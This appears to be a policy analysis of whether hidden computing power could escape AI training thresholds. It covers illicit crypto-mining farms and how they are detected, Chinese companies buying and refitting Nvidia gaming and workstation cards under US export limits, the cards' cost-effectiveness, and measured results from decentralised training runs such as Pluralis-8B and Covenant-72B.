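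More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a service of the mining company Luxor. It combines data from mining pools with data on machine sales and the software that miners install, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), so it depends less on internet addresses than the Cambridge data does. Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14 per cent in late 2025, and Philpot gives 12.2 per cent for mid-2026. China still ranks third, after the United States and Russia.

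Philpot's figure corresponds to 115 quintillion guesses per second. If the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, as recent models typically do, they draw 2.3 to 3.5 GW. The 150,000 RTX 5090s needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in three months would draw about 0.09 GW, roughly 3 per cent as much. A country that banned mining five years ago still seems to have enough of it to hide the electricity use of many very large training runs.

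Some of this mining may not be hidden from officials. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, a miner in Xinjiang said the region had more energy than it could send elsewhere. Local authorities with surplus power may have little reason to look for people who buy it. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) says most of the industry already accepted that mining had never entirely left China. Philpot attributes part of the decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang, so officials there can evidently find some miners when they try.

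Venezuela's hash rate rose by about a fifth in a single quarter of 2026, although the government had reaffirmed a total ban. Philpot attributes this to the state running most of the country's mining. Computing that continues under a ban may be hidden, tolerated or official, and an estimate of the total does not show which.

### How authorities found illegal farms

Authorities noticed most of the illegal farms they have described because the owners were stealing electricity. A grid company compares the power it sends down a local line with the power its customers' meters record. Some power is always lost in the wires, but a sudden increase in the difference suggests that somebody is bypassing a meter.

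In 2026, a grid company in Russia's Amur region found a farm of 16 mining machines in a village by measuring the load at individual customers' premises. Staff took the measurements after load and losses had both risen markedly on that part of the network, according to a company official quoted in Amurskaya Pravda's *ДРСК выявила незаконную майнинговую ферму* (2026). They reported the owner to the police. The company had found six such farms in the region since 2022.

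In Russia's Kemerovo region, power workers found 39 mining machines in a trailer, wired to bypass the electricity meter. Searches of the suspects' homes turned up nine more, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Кузбассе прикрыли незаконную криптоферму* (2026). In Krasnoyarsk, grid staff and police found 150 machines in a hangar.

Malaysia has published the most complete figures. The deputy home minister told parliament that between 2022 and May 2026 authorities had seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*). That is about 25 machines per raid. The energy ministry has linked some 14,000 illegal sites over five years to losses of about $1.1 billion. Police work with the national electricity company and have used drones to look for unusual heat. In July 2026 they arrested three men in Johor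 and seized 71 machines from four premises that had operated for about a month (The Straits Times, 2026, *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency*).

These counts include only the farms that authorities found, so we can't tell from them what proportion went undetected. They indicate what size of farm a grid company can notice. A modern Bitcoin machine draws about 3.3 kilowatts, so the Amur farm used around 50 kilowatts and an average Malaysian one perhaps 80. Under the MIRI treaty proposal, a person could own up to 37 RTX 5090s without registering, and these would use about 21 kilowatts.

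Stealing electricity also made the farms much easier to find. Someone who pays for it creates no unexplained loss for the utility, and a single RTX 5090 running all day uses about 14 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars take in one overnight charge.

In 2026 Mexican authorities raided a cartel's mining farm in the mountains that had 300 graphics cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid*. The farm drew hydroelectric power through industrial transformers and connected to the internet by satellite.

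Authorities who find an unusual electrical load may still misunderstand what it is for. In May 2021 British police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham because heat, wiring and frequent visitors suggested a cannabis farm, and found about 100 Bitcoin mining machines. That July, Ukraine's security service announced it had found an illegal cryptocurrency mining farm in Vinnytsia, with some 3,800 games consoles and more than 500 graphics cards. Ukrainian journalists soon reported that the consoles were automatically playing a football game to earn virtual goods that the owners could sell.

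## Gaming and workstation cards in Chinese AI servers, 2023 to 2026

Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a single year because they could not get enough AI chips, the Financial Times reported in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* attributes the figure to industry insiders. The companies are using the cards for AI, unlike the Ethereum miners who had probably bought about 14 million cards in 18 months.

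A workstation card is a graphics card for the powerful computers that engineers, designers and film studios use. Nvidia often builds it from the same chip as a gaming card. The RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card both use the GB202 chip, but the workstation card has 96 GB of memory instead of 32 and a list price several times as high. The Financial Times figure includes workstation cards, which are not consumer hardware, so it overstates how many consumer cards the companies bought. Even if all the cards had been RTX 5090s, a million of them would equal about 210,000 H100s in the mode normally used for training. That is slightly below the lowest estimate for the Ethereum network.

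### The 2023 limits and the models made for China

The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card when it went on sale in October 2022. It scored about 5,300 on TPP, the US measure of chip speed, which was over the 4,800 limit in the export rules of October 2023. Exporters could still notify the US government of a planned sale, but the government could refuse. Nvidia stopped selling the card in China and introduced the RTX 4090D there in December 2023. The new card had about a tenth fewer processing cores and scored about 4,700.

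Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to meet a limit and it could still do AI, she would "control it the very next day." PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* (2024), which quotes the warning, originally reported that the 4090D had been banned. The card remained legal, and PC Gamer corrected the article after Nvidia explained that the government had only clarified a rule for complete computer systems.

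Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090D, released in January 2025, had the same 32 GB of memory as the ordinary RTX 5090 but a lower limit on AI speed. TechPowerUp called it an excellent choice for smaller AI labs. A second version that August had only 24 GB.

Nvidia also made a reduced workstation card for China, the RTX PRO 6000D, which at first sold badly. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* on the South Korean site iNews24, reports that sales were also weak because Chinese companies thought the card too expensive for its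 performance. Many also hoped that the United States would soon let them buy something better.

That hope faded as the US limits stayed in place. Nvidia discontinued the 6000D, and the card's price in China then doubled. By autumn 2026 the same companies were ordering a similar card in the millions.

### Refitting gaming cards for servers

Gaming cards fit badly into servers. Their coolers are often three or four slots wide and blow hot air inside the case, which works in a PC with one card but not in a server with eight. Chinese workshops therefore move the graphics chip and memory to a new circuit board with a narrow cooler that blows the air out the back. TechPowerUp describes workshops doing this with the RTX 5090D, and says that specialist firms had already modified the RTX 3090 and 4090. Reports of refitted 4090s first appeared in late 2023, about a year after the card's release.

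Some workshops also claim to add memory, which would matter more for AI than a better cooler. TechSpot cites a single Chinese technician as saying that conversions of the RTX 5080 from 16 GB to 32 GB were already common. Sellers in China also offered RTX 5090s with 96 GB in September 2026, but the German site Hartware considered the cards' specifications questionable.

The best evidence of industrial-scale refitting is video that HKEPC, a Hong Kong computer magazine, published in October 2026. *China* (Schräer, 2026) describes a professionally organised workshop where staff unpack RTX 5090s from Asus, Gigabyte, PNY and Nvidia, remove the chips and memory, and solder them to custom boards. An earlier video, described in TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*, showed similar work with automated equipment.

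The videos are good evidence that workshops convert these cards, but Schräer notes that they do not establish how many, who buys them, where the cards came from or whether anyone broke export rules. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) reports that Tom's Hardware estimated, from leaked footage, that workshops were converting thousands of cards a day. Two thousand a day would be 730,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with a card that had almost vanished from American shops. The estimate may at best describe a short burst of activity.

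Nvidia may not officially supply the ordinary RTX 5090 to China. Its partner MSI said in October 2025 that the MSI-branded cards on sale there were unauthorised parallel imports, which traders had bought elsewhere and brought in. Such a card passes through a shop and one or more dealers before it reaches a workshop, which alters it so that it no longer looks like the product Nvidia sold.

### Orders for three million workstation cards

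The largest known orders are for workstation cards. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) says the three companies have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each. Customers across China have ordered more than six million. Nvidia has told them to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from early 2027, so these orders are not evidence of what hardware Chinese companies were using in 2026.

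Reuters relied on two anonymous people for the orders, and a third who confirmed Nvidia's warnings about supply. One company, Tansun Technology, has confirmed its own purchase. It disclosed in a Shenzhen stock exchange filing on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, and warned that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery. The filing is stronger evidence than an unnamed source, but it covers only about a third of one per cent of the reported total.

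Nvidia will deliver only a small part of what the companies have ordered. One of Reuters' sources said that partners might receive 5 to 10 per cent, and another said that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Two weeks later Bloomberg put Chinese orders at $70 billion and expected Nvidia to deliver "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. Bloomberg's 1% is compatible with the 5 to 10 per cent reported by Reuters because it covers a shorter period. The orders probably exceed actual demand, because customers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need.

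A rough upper limit on the cards' speed follows from the export rules. A workstation card that needs no licence must have a TPP below 4,800, which means fewer than 300 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, or 0.3 H100-equivalents:

| Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|
| 6 million (all Chinese orders) | 1,800,000 |
| 150,000 to 300,000 (5 to 10 per cent of the three companies' orders) | 45,000 to 91,000 |
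| 60,000 (1 per cent of all Chinese orders) | 18,000 |

Even the smallest of these deliveries would be large by the standards of the law. If one developer had 60,000 cards of this speed and could make them work together, the cards could perform 10^25 FLOP in 16 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

These cards are also much easier to trace than refitted RTX 5090s. Nvidia and its partners know which companies ordered them, and a listed company may have to announce a large purchase. But because the cards are below the limit, the US government does not receive licence applications from which it could learn who is buying them.

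### What the cards are for

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent plan to use the RTX PRO 5500s mainly for inference (running a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot's users), according to three Reuters sources cited in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The companies have not said this publicly, but the hardware suits inference.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so a single RTX 5090 can run it. Ordinary training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so training the same model needs 112 GB, or at least four of the cards. A card that runs a whole model exchanges no data with other cards, so slow connections between cards matter much less than in training.

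Buyers of gaming cards seem to be smaller. In September 2026 HKEPC reported that many Chinese firms were buying up RTX 5090s to build into AI workstations for sale. Its photographs show pallets of ordinary MSI and Gigabyte cards, according to GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"*. In *Can Nvidia's GeForce gaming GPU really be repurposed for AI computing?* (Patrizio, 2026), Jon Peddie of Jon Peddie Research calls the card "a cheap AI training solution" for small models that fit in 32 GB. He thought it might work for a company's own systems but not for a large cloud provider, which must handle every kind of work.

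None of these reports describes anyone in China training a large model on gaming cards. Training thresholds do not apply to a company that only runs finished models. But developers now do much of their later training by having a model generate huge numbers of answers, which is inference, and then rewarding the good ones. A company that says its cards are for inference has therefore not ruled out using them in training.

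### The RTX 5090 shortage

In early October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* said that Nvidia had stopped making the card to save chips for AI data centres and professional cards. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, attributed the story to industry rumours. Nvidia denied it (Schilling, *GeForce RTX 5090*; EconoTimes, *Nvidia Says RTX 5090 Shipments Will Continue Amid Supply Limits*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, the senior vice president of Nvidia's PC business said production continued and the company was working to keep the card available.

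A company officer's statement on the record is better evidence than a rumour, even though Nvidia would not want to tell gamers that it had abandoned them. The denial does not rule out a sharp cut in production, since Nvidia acknowledged that supply was limited. Nvidia has a strong reason to make such a cut, because the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip as the RTX 5090 and lists for $16,000, eight times the gaming card's launch price.

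Prices are better documented than production. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025. Buyers were paying more than $5,000 by September 2026 and more than $8,000 by 10 October. By 24 October, the cheapest models from Nvidia's partners cost $8,500. Chinese demand for AI hardware must explain some of the increase, but Schräer notes that nobody can tell how much of the shortage the workshops caused.

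### Has scarcity erased the price advantage?

Gaming cards have appealed to AI developers since AlexNet mainly because they have been cheap. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the H100 and the B300, a current data-centre chip that US rules bar from sale to China. All speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic with running sums kept in 32-bit format.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 SXM | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 210 trillion FLOP/s | 990 trillion FLOP/s | about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s |
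| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Connection to neighbouring chips | PCIe slot, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | 1,100 to 1,400 W |
| Price | $1,999 at launch; about $8,500 in October 2026 | about $31,000 (2025) | about $69,000 (2026) |

Nvidia publishes no prices for its data-centre chips, so the H100 and B300 prices are estimates. The H100 estimate comes from the treaty proposal, which valued 16 H100s at about $500,000. The B300 estimate comes from *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026), which reported a black-market price of $1.1 million in China, twice the original cost. If that price was for a standard server with eight B300s, the original cost was about $69,000 per chip, including a share of the server.

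The chips' peak speeds divided by their prices show what a buyer gets for training. For inference, memory bandwidth is often a better guide, because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory each time it generates a token. An RTX 5090 can read a 14 GB model 128 times a second, so it can generate at most 128 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

| Chip and price | Speed per dollar (billion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
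|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 | 105 | 896 |
| RTX 5090 at $5,000 | 42 | 358 |
| RTX 5090 at $8,500 | 25 | 211 |
| RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 | 31 | 112 |
| H100 at $31,000 | 32 | 108 |
| B300 at $69,000 | 33 | 116 |
| B300 at the black-market price of $138,000 | 16 | 58 |

At launch, the RTX 5090 offered 3.3 times as much speed per dollar as an H100. At $5,000 it still offered about a third more, but at $8,500 it offers about a fifth less. The two are equal when the RTX 5090 sells for about $6,600, a price it passed between mid-September and 10 October 2026. Scarcity has therefore erased its advantage for training, at least for a buyer who can choose freely between the two.

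Actual training runs would probably favour the H100 even more. If slow connections kept the gaming cards' utilisation at 30 per cent while the H100s reached 40, the two would provide the same computing power per dollar at an RTX 5090 price of about $4,900. The gaming cards also use nearly four times as much electricity for the same arithmetic, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running enough RTX 5090s to match one H100 costs about $1,800 more a year. However, the H100's price is from 2025 and may have risen too.

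The RTX 5090 is still good value for inference on models that fit in its 32 GB of memory. At $8,500, it offers about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H100 or B300.

Many Chinese buyers cannot choose freely among chips. Compared with a B300 at the black-market price, an RTX 5090 at $8,500 offers 1.5 times as much speed and 3.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. China's main legal alternative in 2025 was the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. It sold for $10,000 to $12,000, according to The Express Tribune (2025). At about 148 trillion FLOP/s, it offered 12 to 15 billion FLOP/s per dollar, about half as much as the RTX 5090 offers even now, although the H20 has three times the memory and better bandwidth per dollar. The RTX PRO 5500, at $11,400, would offer at most 26 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

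Workshops can therefore still sell refitted RTX 5090s at prices that would be hard to justify in the United States. The same scarcity makes gathering consumer cards for a large training run much more expensive. The 15,000 RTX 5090s that could perform 10^25 FLOP in three months would have cost $30 million at the launch price and would now cost about $128 million, if a buyer could find that many.

### The IAPS forecast

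In 2024 Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, tried to forecast this kind of stockpiling. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* combines simulations of Chinese purchases up to 2035 with a review of the technical literature and interviews with experts on distributed computing. It considers three scenarios:

- **Baseline.** Chinese buyers import consumer cards legally and keep their purchases small enough not to provoke tighter controls. IAPS considered this likely if US controls on Chinese chip-making largely succeeded and policy on consumer cards did not change much.
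- **Massive investment.** Buyers spend heavily and still have broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably lead the US government to intervene, and treated it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement.** Buyers have less access to legal imports and must also rely on smuggling.

IAPS estimated that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. High-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much, which made them three to six times more cost-effective in theory.

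The stockpile would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly, but not to keep up with the leading developers. It would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. IAPS therefore thought the supply of Chinese chips would largely determine whether anyone made a serious effort to collect gaming cards. It also named smuggled chips and foreign cloud services as alternatives.

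### How the forecast has held up

IAPS was right that the technical obstacles were manageable. It listed the shape of gaming cards as a practical problem, which workshops now routinely solve. Nvidia's ban on using the cards in data centres has not stopped the trade.

IAPS's estimate of quantity may turn out too low, but it remains untested. IAPS estimated how many consumer cards a determined buyer might gather in ten years for one supercomputer, and nobody has reported a single stockpile anywhere near that size. If the Financial Times is right, Chinese companies bought about that many cards in one year, but the newspaper's total includes workstation cards and many separate buyers.

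IAPS did not foresee the importance of workstation cards. Orders for six million RTX PRO 5500s are on the scale of its massive investment scenario, which it had dismissed because it expected the US government to intervene. So far, Nvidia's limited production, not US intervention, has constrained buyers. If Nvidia made many more of the cards, that would test whether the government would intervene as IAPS expected.

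The speed gap has grown faster than IAPS expected. At the full 16-bit rate, which TPP uses, an H100 is 3.0 times as fast as an RTX 4090, the ratio IAPS gave for 2025. A B300 is 5.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090, more than IAPS expected for 2035. With 32-bit sums, which training normally uses, the ratios are 6 and nearly 11. The comparison with IAPS is rough because these ratios use peak speed and IAPS estimated real training speed, but it supports the warning that data-centre chips were improving faster than gaming cards.

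The cost-effectiveness estimate was accurate at the RTX 5090's launch price, but IAPS expected the advantage to last much longer than it did. Its summary mentions that buyers might lose some access to the market, but not that demand for AI could more than quadruple the price of a gaming card.

IAPS's central claim, that gaming cards would matter only while China lacked alternatives, fits the events of 2026 well. According to the Financial Times report, China doubled its production of AI chips this year but still could not meet demand from its largest technology companies. Fortune (2026) reports a five-year plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres, with domestic companies supplying at least 80 per cent of core technologies such as chips. But a worldwide shortage of memory chips is likely to limit how many AI chips China can make. The shortage also matters for gaming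 cards, which need memory too.

Chinese companies' other options are also constrained. Smuggled chips cost about twice the original price. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies rushed to reserve Nvidia chips for remote use because they feared new US restrictions. The rule on remote access took effect a week later. If the rule works, Chinese companies will have another reason to buy whatever cards they can import.

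IAPS advised the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips until someone found a technical definition that chip designers could not easily get around, and the bureau has kept it. IAPS also wanted the bureau to monitor shipments of consumer cards to China, require exporters to check their customers, and refuse the licence exception both for companies on its restricted list and for any future gaming card well suited to large AI work. IAPS asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to $223 million.

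The bureau has effectively barred the RTX 5090 from China, much as IAPS recommended for future cards, but workshops there still obtain it. IAPS also proposed that chip makers refuse warranties and support for cards used in data centres. That would hardly deter the workshops, because removing a chip from its board already voids any warranty. The IAPS proposal that Nvidia make gaming cards more distinct from data-centre chips is more promising, because Nvidia has its own commercial reasons to do this. The RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory probably does more to keep it out of large training runs than the licence or the export rules.

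## Training language models on home graphics cards over the internet

Gaming cards in a Chinese server can exchange data through the machine they share, but cards in people's homes have to use the internet, which is far too slow for ordinary training methods. The most common way to share the work is data-parallel training, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the machines combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to every parameter, and no machine can continue until all the gradients have been combined.

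Epoch AI (2025), in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, calculated how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It assumed an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, typical of a home connection. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in steps of about 63 million:

14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000 steps

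At every step, each machine sends a 32-bit number for every parameter and receives the combined result, which doubles the traffic:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

The exchanges alone would therefore take 235,000 × 8.3 days, or a little over 5,000 years. An exchange would finish within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

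### Exchanging results less often

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reduced the number of exchanges by having each worker train its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps without contacting the others. Each worker then subtracts the result from the version it started with and sends only the difference. The workers average these differences, use the average to update the shared version, and start again from there. With eight workers, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. For the DeepSeek-sized model, this would cut 5,000 years to about ten.

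The copies drift apart between exchanges, and they drift further with more workers. Epoch AI calculated from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one worker to eight reduces model quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model. That is a long extrapolation from eight workers, but a group that hopes to use thousands of home PCs has to allow for some loss of efficiency.

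DiLoCo was designed for workers much larger than a single gaming card. Each worker trains its own copy of the model, ideally on a group of chips in one place with fast connections between them, and uses slow links only to communicate with other workers.

### Sending smaller updates in the background

Workers can also shorten each message by rounding the numbers they send. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and using 4 bits cuts it to an eighth. Another way is to send only the largest changes. Both methods make the update less accurate, so a worker usually records what it left out and adds it to a later message.

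Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined the two. Their system divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes from each block, one in 64. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block:

64 × 32 ÷ (2 + 12) ≈ 146

Each message is therefore 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit numbers. Workers also exchange messages only once every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of more than 4,000.

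*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a way for workers to keep training while they exchange the model one part at a time. Epoch AI estimates that this method, with infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers, reduces the required bandwidth about 100-fold. However, the results each worker receives are slightly out of date.

Epoch AI judges that these methods have caused a modest loss of quality in the runs so far. But developers have not tested many of them at large scale or together, and the losses may add up.

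### Splitting the model between cards

None of these methods reduces the memory each worker needs, because every worker still has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, an RTX 5090 can hold at most 2 billion parameters, with no working space left. The DeepSeek-sized model would fill 335 cards.

Pipeline parallelism avoids this by dividing a model's layers into successive stages, each on a different machine. Each piece of text goes through the stages in order, and the gradients return through them in reverse. Adding stages reduces the memory each machine needs, but data has to cross the internet between stages for every piece of text.

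The best-documented example is Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research. In Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe in *Agora* (2026), each stage produces 5,120 numbers for every token. For a text of 4,096 tokens, that comes to:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits

Sending this at 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds, while a contributor's card typically needed only about 0.3 seconds to process the text. The designers therefore restricted the model's layers so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120. This cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds but makes the model less flexible, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion.

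Several machines hold copies of each stage, and these copies have to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the machines average 5 per cent of their parameters in the background, so they average each parameter once every 400 steps.

Splitting a model across cards should work better for larger models. When a model becomes twice as wide, the data crossing each boundary between stages doubles, but the arithmetic within each stage quadruples. Beowulf clusters benefited from a similar effect when each PC had a larger block of fluid to simulate. Avraham and colleagues conclude that slow connections will matter less as models grow. However, they acknowledge that if the cards' memory stays the same, a larger model needs more stages, and each one adds another trip across the internet. Nobody has yet trained a much larger model on gaming cards, so it is not known which effect would dominate.

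### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained the model from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on 500 billion tokens of web text, with help from anyone whose hardware qualified. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Avraham and colleagues measured a somewhat higher total, 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures exceed the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI treaty proposal would require approval, but are only about 0.3 per cent of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

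The machines processed about 170,000 tokens per second. For the same peak speed, this was 63 per cent of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. The machines' combined peak speed was equal to that of about 40 H100s, so roughly 25 H100s in one data centre could have done the same work in the same time. During the fastest part of the run, utilisation averaged 24 per cent over all the stages and about 20 per cent in those that outside contributors could join.

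#### Who supplied the computing power

Avraham and colleagues report that 330 nodes, "predominantly consumer GPUs", contributed over the whole run, though Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards made up 55 per cent of the 330, L40S data-centre cards made up 22 per cent, and the rest were workstation cards.

For much of the run, gaming cards were also a minority of the machines connected at any one time. Their share fell from about 49 per cent in late May to about 40 per cent in late June, when the L40S was the most common card.

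Pluralis ran 44 machines in data centres. Twenty-four handled the first and last stages without outside contributors and provided 30 per cent of the run's combined peak speed. The other 20 worked alongside contributors in the five middle stages. The company's machines also did all the averaging, because a contributor who left in the middle of a round would have disrupted it for everyone. No outsiders took part in the first 5,000 of the run's 60,000 steps.

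Pluralis probably supplied more than half of the computing power. Its 24 machines in the first and last stages each had the peak speed of an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. If its other 20 machines were the same, its share was about 56 per cent. With the mix of cards connected in late May, gaming cards would have supplied only about 13 per cent. Pluralis-8B is good evidence that gaming cards can do part of the work of training a model over the internet, but it does not show that they can do so without a reliable core of better machines.

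Pluralis reports that an earlier run used far more cards, training a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet with more than 1,700 "consumer-grade GPUs". That run is a better sign of how many people will take part, but the total number of cards that joined does not show how much computing power was available at any moment.

#### What a contributor needed

To join Pluralis-8B, a machine needed:

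- a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, which excludes the RTX 5080 and most other gaming cards
- 80 GB of main memory, where Agora keeps the optimizer's running averages to save space on the card
- a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second
- a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

Pluralis had estimated that a machine in the middle stages would need 113 to 186 megabits per second of bandwidth, two to three times the typical home upload speed in Epoch AI's calculation. Passing data between stages takes about 40 megabits per second, and averaging adds a burst of 73 to 145, depending on the number format. In tests at 50 and 100 megabits per second, machines failed to complete the averaging more often.

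Most contributors had much more than the minimum. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Few gaming PCs have even 128 GB, so many contributors were probably using servers, some perhaps rented. The run is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary homes than it would seem from its list of graphics cards.

Above 200 megabits per second, extra bandwidth did not increase the work a machine did. Network delay seemed to matter more. The machines with the longest delays processed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with the shortest. However, the machines with the longest delays also tended to have slower cards, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

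#### How well the model trained

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text, so lower is better. Pluralis-8B's loss stayed slightly above that of a 27,000-step comparison run in a data centre. The comparison model had the same restricted layers and the same infrequent averaging, so the small gap measures how much using unreliable, scattered machines raised the loss. It does not include any increase caused by the compression that made training on those machines possible.

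The run was robust to turnover among contributors, who joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many dropped out at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines completed the averaging.

Adding machines did not always help. The last stage was the slowest and held up the others, but Pluralis decided not to give it more machines. It expected the extra copies to drift further apart, and judged that this would outweigh the added speed. DiLoCo has the same weakness, so adding more cards to a run can't be expected to bring a proportional gain.

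Pluralis had enough volunteers for a run of this size. Computers at 612 internet addresses sent requests to join, and Pluralis admitted 208 at least once. Nearly nine in ten of the rejected requests arrived when the run was full.

### Larger runs on data-centre chips

The training runs over the internet that used the most compute have connected groups of data-centre chips. The first prominent one was INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect completed in late 2024 with a selected group of contributors. It used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and rounded its updates to 8 bits. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 or 8 minutes exchanging results.

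Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, used about eight times the training compute of INTELLECT-1. Anyone could join the training without approval, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, data-centre chips more than twice as fast as an H100. This requirement follows from the memory limit, because a model this size fits in the memory of eight B200s during training but would fill that of 36 RTX 5090s. Renting eight B200s cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

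| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 17 groups of eight B200s on average |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 separate A100s |
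| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to about 60 contributors' cards and 44 company machines |

Contributors to Covenant-72B received payment through a blockchain. In each round, software tested whether a sample of the submitted updates improved the model, and selected updates from up to 20 groups to use. The scheme discouraged people from copying others' work or sending useless updates. It also attracted more groups than the run could use, so new groups quickly replaced any that left.

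Lidin and colleagues report that the groups spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of training, with connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. With the compression described above, each group's update is about 2 GB, so downloading updates from 19 other groups at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The actual connections were probably faster, but even with ten-minute exchanges, the chips would have trained for two-thirds of the time.

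Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several tests of common sense. The models' training data differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it makes a severe loss of quality unlikely.

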